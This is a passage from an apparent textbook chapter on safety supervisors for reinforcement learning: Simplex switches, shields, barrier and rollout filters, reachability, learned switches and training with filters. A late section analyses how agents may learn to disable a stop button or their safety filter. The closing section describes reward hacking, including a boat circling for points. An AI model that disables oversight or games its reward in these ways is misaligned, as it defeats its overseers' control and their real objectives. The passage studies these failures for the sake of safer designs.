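The *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs the policy with a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify. It also needs a safe set, a region in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give a rule of this form:

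$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if it keeps the predicted state in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the safe set contains every combination of distance and speed from which the car can still stop before the obstacle. At 40 m, the switch does nothing. If it checks ten times a second and the policy keeps the car's speed constant, the car travels 1.5 m between checks, so the switch applies the brakes about 24 m from the obstacle.

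If the model is right and the fallback works from every state in the set, the system never leaves the set, whatever the policy proposes. But a fault can disable the fallback. The hot-water tank's fallback against cold water is to run the burner at full power, which is impossible if the burner has failed.

### Computing a shield from written rules

Some safety rules concern a sequence of events rather than a single limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which a designer writes such rules in temporal logic and software derives the supervisor, called a *shield*, from them.

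Their worked example is also a hot-water tank, but here the controller operates the inlet valve. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The software then proceeds in four steps:

1. It turns the rules into an automaton that tracks the valve's recent positions and detects violations.
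2. It turns a rough model of the tank into a second automaton, called the *abstraction*. This contains the possible flows but leaves out the heater, whose energy use the policy has to learn about.
3. It combines the two into a game with 602 states. One player chooses the valve position, and the other chooses any flows that the abstraction permits.
4. It finds the states from which the first player can obey the rules forever, whatever the flows. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of these states.

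The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would take the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 it would reach 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the system obeys the rules whatever the policy does, and that the shield blocks an action only if behaviour the abstraction permits could then make a violation unavoidable. Both results require a correct abstraction. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can take the level to 102. Any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the controller in the game, so the shield is not designed to handle such a fault.

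The abstraction can leave out whatever doesn't affect the rules, which keeps the game small. But it must have a finite number of states, so a designer has to divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges.

### Making the smallest safe change

Simplex offers only two actions, the policy's and the fallback's. A *control barrier function* filter can choose anything in between. The designer supplies a function *h* that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the car:

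$$h = 2ad - v^2$$

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle. The function is positive when the car can stop with room to spare. At 40 m it equals 400 − 225 = 175. At each step, the filter finds the action closest to the policy's that satisfies a condition on how fast *h* changes:

$$\min_u \; (u - u_{\text{policy}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters built on this condition. The condition limits how fast *h* can fall, in proportion to its current value. With α = 0.5 per second, *h* can lose at most 39% of its value in a second, and with α = 2, at most 86%. In both cases, *h* never becomes negative.

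If *u* is the car's acceleration, the distance changes at the rate −*v* and the speed at the rate *u*. The condition then becomes a limit on acceleration:

$$\dot h = -2av - 2vu \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \le \frac{\alpha h}{2v} - a$$

At 40 m, α = 0.5 limits acceleration to 0.5 × 175/30 − 5, or about −2.1 m/s², so the car must already be braking. With α = 2, the limit is about +6.7 m/s², which most cars cannot reach, so the filter does not change the policy's action.

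The table shows what happens if the policy keeps trying to drive at 15 m/s:

| Supervisor | Distance at which it first intervenes | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, α = 0.5 | 52.5 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| Barrier filter, α = 2 | 30 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| Simplex switch | 24 m | 5 m/s² |

The barrier filter starts braking at the stopping distance plus 1/α seconds of travel. A small α therefore gives a gentler stop but takes control from the policy much earlier.

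Full braking satisfies the condition whenever *h* is at least zero, so this filter always has a safe action available. That depends on the choice of *h*. If the designer had used only the distance, *h* = *d*, the condition would become *v* ≤ α*d*, which does not contain the acceleration. With α = 2, the filter would not intervene until the car was 7.5 m from the obstacle, 15 m past the point where it needed to start braking. Kim and colleagues describe constructing a valid function as the main difficulty, because it has to account for the limits of the brakes or motors as well as the position of the obstacle.

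### Simulating the fallback first

A designer who can't write down the safe set may still know a manoeuvre that ends safely, such as braking to a halt. A *rollout filter* simulates this manoeuvre before allowing an action. Hamilton and colleagues note that this usually takes more computation than checking a formula, but it avoids having to define the safe set in advance, which is hard to do without being overly cautious. One version, *model predictive shielding*, works as follows:

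1. Simulate the policy for one control interval.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback for a fixed time.
3. Check that the whole path stays within the limits and ends in a region where the fallback can keep the system forever. For the car, this could mean standing still in front of the obstacle.
4. If the path passes, apply the policy's action. Otherwise apply the fallback's.

Each successful check also shows that a safe manoeuvre will be available at the next step. So if the first check succeeds and the model is right, the system stays safe from then on.

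If the original hot-water tank were at 50 °C at 5:00, the filter would simulate each burner setting for an hour, followed by full power. It would block turning the burner off and allow half power, as an ideal filter would, without anyone having to calculate the edge of the viability kernel. The decisions match because full power is the best possible response to a cold tank. With a weaker fallback, the filter would also block actions that a better fallback could have made safe.

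The timing of the fallback matters too. Kim and colleagues tested three filters in a simulated hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The robot could move at only 1.5 m/s, and its fallback was to retreat into a side pocket. In a second test, a car had a clear lane ahead, but its fallback was to change lanes. The table shows how often each filter left the policy in control:

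| Filter | Hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter based on the fallback | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. *Gatekeeper* also simulates the fallback, but it tries many times for switching to it, up to 10 seconds ahead in the hallway, and lets the policy continue if any of them works. The robot can then pass through places from which an immediate retreat would fail. But it may have no fallback available for part of the way, so safety depends on the predictions of the robot's and the obstacle's movements staying accurate for longer.

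Other predictive filters optimise a new escape route at every step instead of using a fixed fallback. This is more flexible but requires solving a harder problem in real time.

### Calculating the largest safe set

A *reachability filter* calculates the largest safe set directly instead of relying on a particular fallback. It uses a *safety value function*, which gives the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does everything possible to stay safe from now on:

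$$V(s) = \min\left\{\, g(s),\ \max_u V(s') \,\right\}$$

Here *g* is the current margin and *s′* is the state that follows action *u*. If disturbances are possible, the calculation uses the worst next state. A computer starts with *V* = *g* in every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

If the margin is the car's distance to the obstacle, *V* is the distance left after an emergency stop. *V* is 17.5 m when the car starts 40 m from the obstacle and −2.5 m when it starts 20 m away. The states where *V* is at least zero form the viability kernel. The filter passes any action that leads to a state in the kernel, and otherwise chooses the action that leads to the highest *V*.

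The calculation normally needs a grid with a point for every combination of the state variables' values. With 100 values for each variable, the car's distance and speed require 10,000 points. Six variables require a trillion, and exact calculation stops being practical at roughly that size. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴. Kim and colleagues calculated the kernel for a robot with four variables, but they say the method takes too much computation to use in real time on systems with many variables.

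Many newer filters therefore train a neural network to approximate *V*. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists applications that include walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. The training can itself be reinforcement learning, with the safety margin replacing the reward. This objective has no terms for fuel or speed, so the training can't trade safety for them as it could with an ordinary reward that includes a safety term.

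The guarantee then depends on how accurate the approximation is. If the network overestimates *V* by 1 m near the edge of the kernel, the supervisor doesn't brake until the car is 21.5 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 3 m/s. The designer could require *V* to be at least 1 m instead of zero, but this restores the guarantee only if the network never overestimates *V* by more than 1 m, and testing a sample of states cannot prove that.

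### RECREG and the price of a learned guarantee

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) sets out conditions under which a learned supervisor can have a guarantee. The method simultaneously trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rules. The backup's objective has no discounting, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

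Before each action, the supervisor estimates the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the probability is below the allowance for that step, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

Suppose the allowances for all steps add up to at most 5%, and the backup policy keeps the risk below 5% from every starting state. Goodall and Belardinelli proved that the total probability of a violation is then at most 5%, whatever the task policy proposes. An equal split over 1,000 steps allows only 0.005% per step, which they say is typically too cautious. Their less restrictive alternative subtracts only each step's immediate risk from the remaining budget.

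The proof assumes that the supervisor can judge the risks correctly. The method has three modes for different levels of knowledge:

| What the designer starts with | How the supervisor estimates risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| The exact transition probabilities | Calculates it | From the start of training |
| No model, but builds one by counting outcomes | Calculates it from the estimated model | With high probability, after enough data |
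| No model, and does not build one | Learns it directly | As training continues without end |

"Enough data" can be a very large amount. In the second mode, the number of times the learner must try each action in each state grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S|$$

where *H* is the number of steps within which danger must become visible, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk and |*S*| is the number of states. For 10 steps, an error of 0.1% and 1,000 states, this is 100 billion, before a constant and a logarithmic factor. The count includes dangerous actions, which the learner would have to try as well.

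The method needed far less data in practice. In small simulated tasks, RECREG met its safety target in almost every case, and most of the cases where it fell short were in the larger tasks. For tasks with images or continuous states, neural networks replace the tables, and the guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this version on the Atari game Seaquest, with safety rules that included surfacing within 30 steps of picking up a diver. It scored higher than the methods they compared it with and had a low rate of violations.

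### Wrong models, wasted performance and chattering

An exact calculation can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a wet road reduces the car's maximum braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The car now needs 28.1 m to stop, but the Simplex switch still triggers only 24 m from the obstacle, so the car hits it at 5.7 m/s. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 never brakes harder than 3.2 m/s², which is still possible on the wet road, so the car stops in time.

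Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model. One remedy is to design for a range of possible behaviour. If the designer assumes braking of 4 m/s², the switch works on the wet road but intervenes more than 5 m too early on a dry one.

Such caution reduces performance, sometimes to zero. Hsu and colleagues note that a safe set is usually easy to find, since a robot in a static environment can avoid every collision by never moving. It is harder to find one large enough to be useful. They recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe opportunity to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

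Another drawback is *chattering*, in which the supervisor and the policy repeatedly undo each other's actions. Suppose the policy tries to drive at 15 m/s behind a lorry travelling at 10 m/s. The car closes the gap, the Simplex switch brakes until the gap is safe, and the policy accelerates again. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies that didn't account for a filter kept triggering it in this way. A barrier filter makes smoother corrections, but such a policy may still keep driving the car towards the safety limit.

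### Blending the policy with the fallback

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, published in June 2026, replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Their system, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions according to a margin *m*, which falls from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at its edge:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{\kappa(1-m)} - 1}{e^{\kappa} - 1}$$

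With a larger κ, the fallback gains influence later. Suppose the policy's action would keep the car's speed constant and *m* is 0.5. With κ = 1, the fallback has a weight of 38% and the car brakes at 1.9 m/s². With κ = 5, the weight is 8% and the car brakes at 0.4 m/s². The mixing also reduces the random variation in the policy's actions as the system approaches the edge.

Mixing the policy's and fallback's actions does not alone guarantee safety. If the policy steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, averaging their actions may send the vehicle straight into it. AutoSafe therefore keeps a hard switch, which gives the fallback full control when the monitor detects an imminent violation.

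Training adjusts κ together with the policy to increase the return. In cart-pole tests, κ rose, reducing the fallback's influence, when the task required the cart to be further from the fallback's target position. The early precautions are therefore still part of the objective, where performance can outweigh them, and only the hard switch is outside it.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a Simplex switch and a barrier filter while policies learned four simulated tasks. The table shows average returns over five runs, with violations in brackets:

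| Task | Simplex switch | Barrier filter | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 385 (0) | 448 (44) | 478 (0) |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124 (0) | −143 (13) | −131 (0) |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 18 (50) | 132 (877) | 741 (0) |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,881 (0.2) | 13 (17,502) | 2,015 (0) |

AutoSafe had no violations in any task. It improved return most clearly on the quadrotor, where the other two methods' abrupt overrides disrupted learning. On the four-legged robot, its lead over the Simplex switch was smaller than the variation between runs. A barrier filter with a valid barrier function and an accurate model should also have no violations, so the filter's results suggest that these conditions are hard to meet for flying and walking robots.

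AutoSafe also trained a controller for a real cart and pole, with a small Raspberry Pi computer choosing actions 50 times a second. This speed is easier to achieve because AutoSafe doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem at each step. But the designer still has to supply a verified fallback and a safe set from a model of the controlled system.

### Calling a human

A supervisor can also hand over to a person. The alarm then has to be rare enough that one person can watch several systems, and early enough to leave time to act. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, base such an alarm on how much a few mistakes would cost. They define the *criticality* of a moment as the expected loss of return if random actions replace the policy's next *n* actions:

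$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}[\,G \mid \text{policy}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,G \mid n \text{ random actions, then policy}\,]$$

In this method, the safety margin is a number of mistakes rather than a distance. It is the largest number of random actions that, with about 95% confidence, would cause a loss no greater than a chosen amount.

Measuring criticality requires many simulated replays, which take too long during operation. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a quick substitute, the difference between the policy network's highest and lowest scores for the available actions. They collected data from 1,000 games to see how this difference relates to the true criticality, and built a table that converts the difference into a safety margin.

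Grushin and colleagues tested the method on Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemy ships. For a policy trained with the A3C algorithm, 47% of the losses occurred in the 5% of decisions with the lowest safety margins. An alarm that covered a random 5% of decisions would catch about 5% of the losses. The researchers conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the policy's errors.

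That assumes a person could react in time and would know a better action. The earlier, two-page *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives average margins shortly before the player's ship was destroyed, for a tolerated loss of 0.5 points:

| Training algorithm | Average over all games | Four steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 3.09 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
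| APE-X | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Four steps before the loss, the margin was already well below average with A3C but still at its usual level with APE-X, another training algorithm. An alarm based on the highest 5% of the substitute scores would have caught only 22% of the APE-X policy's losses, even at the last moment.

The substitute also comes from the policy's own network, so a danger the policy hasn't learned to recognise may not trigger the alarm. In the table-tennis game Pong, the A3C policy won almost every point, but its network still appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations.

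## Training a policy with the supervisor in the loop

A designer can add a supervisor after training, but the policy then faces overrides it has never experienced. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal in 20 seconds through a narrow gap or in 30 seconds by a wider route. If it trains without a supervisor, it learns to use the gap. A supervisor added later blocks the gap, so the robot has to turn back and the trip takes 45 seconds. If the robot had trained with the supervisor, it would have learned to take the wider route.

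In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) analysed several ways of including the filter in training, both in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone. They report that the policy learns to account for the filter and performs better as a result. But training with a supervisor might hinder learning, and the policy might come to rely on the supervisor.

### What a perfect filter costs

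Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a good enough filter does not lower the return a policy can eventually reach. They treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action *a* in state *s*, the filter φ maps it to φ(*s*, *a*), and the learner receives the reward and next state that follow from the executed action. Any standard algorithm can train in this *filtered MDP* without information about the filter.

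The theorem assumes a perfect (least restrictive) filter, which changes an action only if that action would take the system out of the viability kernel.

Every run must also start inside the kernel, rewards must be bounded, and neither the system nor the filter may change over time. The last condition excludes supervisors that change during training, such as AutoSafe's blend of policy and fallback.

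Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the kernel during training, however bad the policy is. Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge on the filtered MDP, under their usual conditions. The best policy in the filtered MDP, run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

The proof of the last result compares two equations for the best achievable return *V*, one with the filter and one in which the designer has deleted every unsafe action:

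$$\max_{a \in A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

The two sides are equal because the filter never outputs an unsafe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Because of discounting, each problem has only one solution *V*, so the best return is the same in both.

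When the hot-water tank is at 50 °C at 5:00, for example, the safe burner settings are half power and above. If the filter raises any lower setting to half power, the policy can still produce every safe outcome but no unsafe one. With a stricter filter, such as the fixed threshold of 53 °C, the same argument guarantees only the best policy among those that stay above the threshold.

The theorem describes the final result of training but not how long training takes, and real filters are rarely perfect. Oh and colleagues therefore tested approximate filters on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In the first task, a simulated two-wheeled car drives to a goal among four pillars. In the second, it follows a circle as fast as possible. A square wall surrounds the car in both tasks.

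Each of the car's observations contains 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute the kernel exactly. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates the safety value function. They built two filters from these. The value filter relies on the network's estimate, while the rollout filter simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy to check that the car can safely come to a near stop.

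Oh and colleagues trained five policies with each method, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. There were no violations with the rollout filter. The value filter allowed some because of errors in the network, but fewer than occurred with CPO or with SAC, a standard algorithm for which a violation ended the run. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of CPO and SAC. On the circle task, the rollout filter produced the fastest learning and the highest return. They suggest that it removed unsafe attempts, leaving more of the training data for useful driving.

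These results, including the count of violations, leave out the filter's own training. Its networks trained for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the policies. A designer can use one filter for many tasks without retraining it, as long as the system and its limits stay the same.

### Policies that come to depend on the supervisor

Hamilton and colleagues studied what happens when the supervisor is removed. They had earlier tried to replicate studies of safe learning and found that almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they compared every method under the same conditions. They then trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each finished policy 100 times with a supervisor and without one.

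The main task was docking a spacecraft. It starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The supervisor enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. The table shows results for docking in two dimensions with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own actions. Half of the set-ups shown also subtracted points for overrides during training.

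| Supervisor during training | Penalty for overrides | Docked with supervisor | Docked without | Overrides per run with supervisor | Steps over the speed limit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch, predefined safe set | No | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Simplex switch, predefined safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Simplex switch, simulated fallback | No | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Simplex switch, simulated fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
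| Barrier filter, predefined safe set | No | 96% | 23% | 288 | 127 |
| Barrier filter, predefined safe set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |

Without a penalty, the policies trained with a simulated fallback or a barrier filter mostly failed to dock when the supervisor was removed. Those in the first row docked almost as often without the supervisor as with it, but they broke the speed limit for 155 steps, so they depended on it for safety. The penalty removed that dependence in the second row but not in the fourth or sixth.

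The size of the penalty probably explains the difference. Each override subtracted only 0.001 points, while docking added 1 point, so the 108 overrides in the fourth row subtracted about 0.1 points in total. Each step over the speed limit subtracted at least another 0.1 points. The scores suggest that the craft was usually over the limit when the first supervisor overrode it, so 242 overrides would have lowered the score by about 24 points. With the barrier filter, training eliminated the speeding, which had the larger penalty, but 199 overrides remained. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

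Hamilton and colleagues also trained policies without a supervisor, using only a penalty for speeding. When tested alone, these policies exceeded the speed limit for about one step per run. They docked in 68% to 93% of runs, depending on the batch, so small differences between rows of the table mean little. Hamilton and colleagues judged this simple approach the most effective overall. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend combining a supervisor with a penalty for overrides.

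Not all policies came to depend on the supervisor. Most that learned to balance a pendulum did so equally well with and without it. Policies trained with SAC rarely learned to dock under any set-up, so those docking tests are weak evidence about dependence.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Oh and colleagues' theorem applies to the policy and the filter together, with the filter left on. Hamilton and colleagues switched the filter off. A policy that is optimal with the filter on can be dangerous without it.

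In the tank example, a filter raises low settings to half power at 5:00, so proposing "off" leads to the same fuel cost and temperature as proposing "half power." Training therefore doesn't favor either proposal. A policy that proposes "off" every morning is optimal as long as the filter works, but the tank will go cold on the first day the filter fails.

A penalty for overrides breaks the tie. With a perfect filter, the policy can always propose the action that the filter would have substituted, so it can avoid the penalty without changing what the system does. The best achievable return stays the same, but the best policy is now one that never triggers the filter. In theory, any penalty above zero has this effect, whereas a penalty for failure must exceed a threshold. In practice, the override penalty must be large enough to affect training, and 0.001 points apparently was not. A policy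 that still chooses its actions partly at random will also keep some distance from the edge of the kernel to avoid accidental overrides, and this can reduce performance.

Even a designer who plans to keep the filter has a reason to want a policy that doesn't rely on it. If a wet road makes the filter's braking model wrong, a policy that already brakes early still provides some protection, unlike one that waits for the filter to intervene.

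### What to record when the filter changes an action

A learner improves its policy from records of states, actions and rewards. When the filter changes an action, the designer has to decide what goes into the record. Suppose the tank's policy proposes turning the burner off and the filter applies half power:

| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Off | Minus the cost of fuel at half power |
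| Proposal with penalty | Off | Minus the cost of fuel at half power, minus a penalty |
| Executed action | Half power | Minus the cost of fuel at half power |
| Both | One record of the second kind and one of the third | As above |

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on a simulated drone that hovers in a vertical plane, using five versions of common algorithms with ten runs each. Recording the proposal with a penalty produced the highest returns and the fewest overrides. On average, it even outperformed the same algorithms without a filter, which kept violating the safety limits after their training had levelled off.

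Recording the executed action helped training when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but hurt it when the filter substituted a random safe one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the random substitute is often an action the policy would rarely choose. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, so such records distort its updates. Algorithms that can learn from any stored experience, such as SAC, are less affected.

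Hamilton and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they recorded executed actions with PPO, none of the policies trained with the first supervisor in the table docked. On the pendulum task, policies trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the supervisor but only 65 on average without it. The training records included good corrections but did not indicate that the policies' own proposals were the problem.

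Krasowski and colleagues also compared three ways of enforcing safety: replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, moving it to the nearest safe one, and *masking*, which lets the policy choose only among safe actions. All three prevented every violation. Random replacement gave the best returns on average, although it is among the simplest to build. The nearest safe action lies on the edge of what is permitted, so after a few corrections in a row the filter has very few safe actions left. A small numerical error can then leave it with none.

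Masking works well when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, but is harder when actions are continuous. The version the researchers tested required the safe actions to form a box centred in the set of all actions. They caution that they compared the methods on only two small stabilisation tasks, and that a constant penalty might not work as well elsewhere.

### Taking the supervisor out of training

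*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a supervisor contributes when the policy also decides how often to act. The policy chooses an action and how long to hold it before the next measurement. Longer intervals save communication but give the system more time to drift. If a short prediction shows the system tilting too far, the supervisor applies a conventional controller and returns to the shortest interval. The policy loses 100 points for each override.

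The researchers then trained policies without the override or its penalty. The table shows the average interval each version achieved:

| System | With supervisor and penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |
| Drone in three dimensions | 0.302 s | 0.310 s |

On the first three systems, the supervised policies could wait 1.3 to 1.8 times as long between actions. On the three-dimensional drone, removing the supervisor roughly doubled a measure of how far the drone tilted but did not shorten the intervals. The supervised policy for this drone triggered no overrides in its tests, so any advantage it had must have come from training. Because Haroon and colleagues removed the override and the penalty together, their experiment does not show which mattered.

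Haroon and colleagues also replaced the override with a Lagrangian penalty on the same safety condition. On the first three systems, the intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than with the supervisor, and the violation rate reached 35% on the planar drone. They argue that a hard override lets the policy choose long intervals, while a soft penalty pushes it toward shorter ones. But on the three-dimensional drone, the Lagrangian version matched the supervised one without any violations. They had switched to SAC for that drone, and they say its built-in preference for varied actions kept the policy away from the limit.

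The choice of algorithm also affects how well training with a supervisor works. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more than SAC. In Haroon and colleagues' tests, PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the supervisor. Different rewards may explain the disagreement. The reward values in Hamilton and colleagues' docking task had been chosen for PPO, while Haroon and colleagues used rare, large penalties, which suit algorithms that, unlike PPO, can replay stored experience. Neither ranking will necessarily hold for a new system.

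### Can overrides teach a policy to avoid its supervisor?

The policies in these experiments had no way to interfere with their supervisors. If a policy could interfere, training might favour actions that prevent overrides.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP with a rule for how the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. They call the result a *modified-action MDP*. The rule can describe a safety filter, an operator who presses a stop button, or damage that a machine does to itself. They found that some common algorithms ignore the modifications completely, while others avoid, to varying degrees, modifications that reduce reward.

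Suppose a robot earns 1 point a minute for ten minutes of work, but an operator always stops it after five. The robot can also spend the first minute disabling the stop button, during which it earns nothing. The value of each choice depends on what the learning algorithm assumes about later actions:

| Assumption about later actions | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will carry out whatever it chooses | 10 points | 9 points |
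| The operator will stop the robot after five minutes | 5 points | 9 points |

*Q-learning*, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning algorithms, makes the first assumption. It estimates the return of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The formula uses the best next action even if the operator is about to prevent it. *SARSA*, a related algorithm, uses the value of one specific next action instead of the best one. If this is the action the policy chose, SARSA also doesn't account for the operator. If it is the action the robot carried out, which is standing still after a stop, the low value of standing still lowers the value of the earlier steps. Disabling the off-switch then looks worthwhile, and according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), this version of SARSA tries to do so.

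Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier introduced *safe interruptibility*. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it. They showed that Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions, and that SARSA has it after a small change. Langlois and Everitt likewise conclude that developers can choose an algorithm that prevents a policy from learning to get around interruptions.

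Q-learning is unaffected by the operator's interventions only if the training data record the executed actions. If the data record the proposed actions instead, as in Oh and colleagues' filtered MDP, the learner treats being stopped as a consequence of proposing to work, and even Q-learning will learn to disable the button.

Ignoring overrides from a permanent safety filter is usually the wrong behaviour. A delivery robot that did so would keep heading for the blocked gap. The designer wants the policy to account for the filter's overrides but not the operator's, and could record the two kinds differently.

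Planning around a filter is harmless if the policy cannot affect the filter. Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes that it cannot, because their filter is a fixed function of the state and the proposed action. That assumption would fail if the policy could disable the filter, for example by draining the battery that powers it. A penalty for overrides would then add to the incentive to disable the filter, because doing so would also avoid the penalty.

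### Training the supervisor with a reward

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, train the switch between an untrusted controller and a fallback, keeping both controllers fixed. At each step, the learned switching policy chooses which controller is active. The policy might receive one point for every step in which the untrusted controller is active, and it receives a large penalty in unsafe states.

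Miller and colleagues are motivated by the fact that the Simplex rule, though safe, can be too cautious. In their example, a system has a starting state, a second state and a failure state. The fallback keeps the system in the starting state, while the untrusted controller moves it to the second state and back. If the fallback takes over in the second state, the system fails.

The Simplex rule never lets the untrusted controller act here, because that controller's first step leads to a state from which the fallback fails. But using the untrusted controller all the time is safe and, with γ = 0.9, earns 10 points, while the Simplex rule earns none.

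For a system without randomness that has *n* states and rewards between 0 and *r*<sub>max</sub>, Miller and colleagues proved that the following penalty is sufficient:

$$p = \frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

If the best achievable return is zero or more, the optimal switching policy never fails and is the best of all the safe ones. If that return is negative, no safe switching policy exists for those two controllers. The penalty grows very quickly with the number of states, *n*. With γ = 0.995, a maximum reward of 1 and 10,000 states, it would be about 10<sup>24</sup>. In their experiments, the researchers replaced *n* with the length of a run, which gives a penalty of about 1,500 for 400 steps.

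They tested the method on five simulated tasks, from one car following another to a group of four aircraft following a leader. The learned switch often kept the untrusted controller in use over 50% more of the time than two conventional supervisors did. In two tasks with obstacles, one of the conventional supervisors used the untrusted controller more, which shows that training had not found the best switching policy there.

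The learned switch caused no violations, even from starting positions not seen in training. The conventional supervisors sometimes caused violations, but in every task except car following they checked only whether the untrusted controller was about to cause a failure. Miller and colleagues had themselves shown that this rule is unsafe, because the fallback may take over too late. A supervisor that also checked whether the fallback could still succeed would have been a fairer comparison for safety, though they note that the region needed for this check is hard to compute.

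The theorem applies to the optimal switching policy, but the experiments used neural networks that may not be optimal. The researchers tested the networks during training and chose the best performer among those that had been safe. The evidence for the learned switch's safety therefore comes from simulation, and an engineer would still have to verify the network before relying on it as the final safeguard. Adding a conventional Simplex switch behind it would restore a guarantee but also bring back the caution the learned switch was meant to avoid.

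## How safety learned from a reward can fail

The theorems about failure penalties describe the optimal policy for a correct reward. But the reward may measure the wrong thing, or training may include too few failures for the policy to learn from. A policy can also learn a goal that only happened to fit its training, and the system it controls can change after training. These problems remain even if the designer has chosen every weight well. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write that an agent whose objective doesn't match the true one cannot be safe, however good its algorithm is.

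### Rewards that measure a stand-in for the hazard

A reward can use only quantities that someone measures or predicts. Suppose the hot-water tank's only temperature sensor is near the top, where the hottest water collects. A policy could keep the top third at 60 °C and let the rest cool to 30 °C. Bacteria could grow in the cooler water, but the policy would lose no reward for temperature. It would also use less fuel than a policy that heats the whole tank, so training would favour it.

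Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *reward gaming*. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, from a boat-racing game. The reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in one place, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. The fusion controller that held its plasma but strained the auxiliary coils is a similar case on real hardware.

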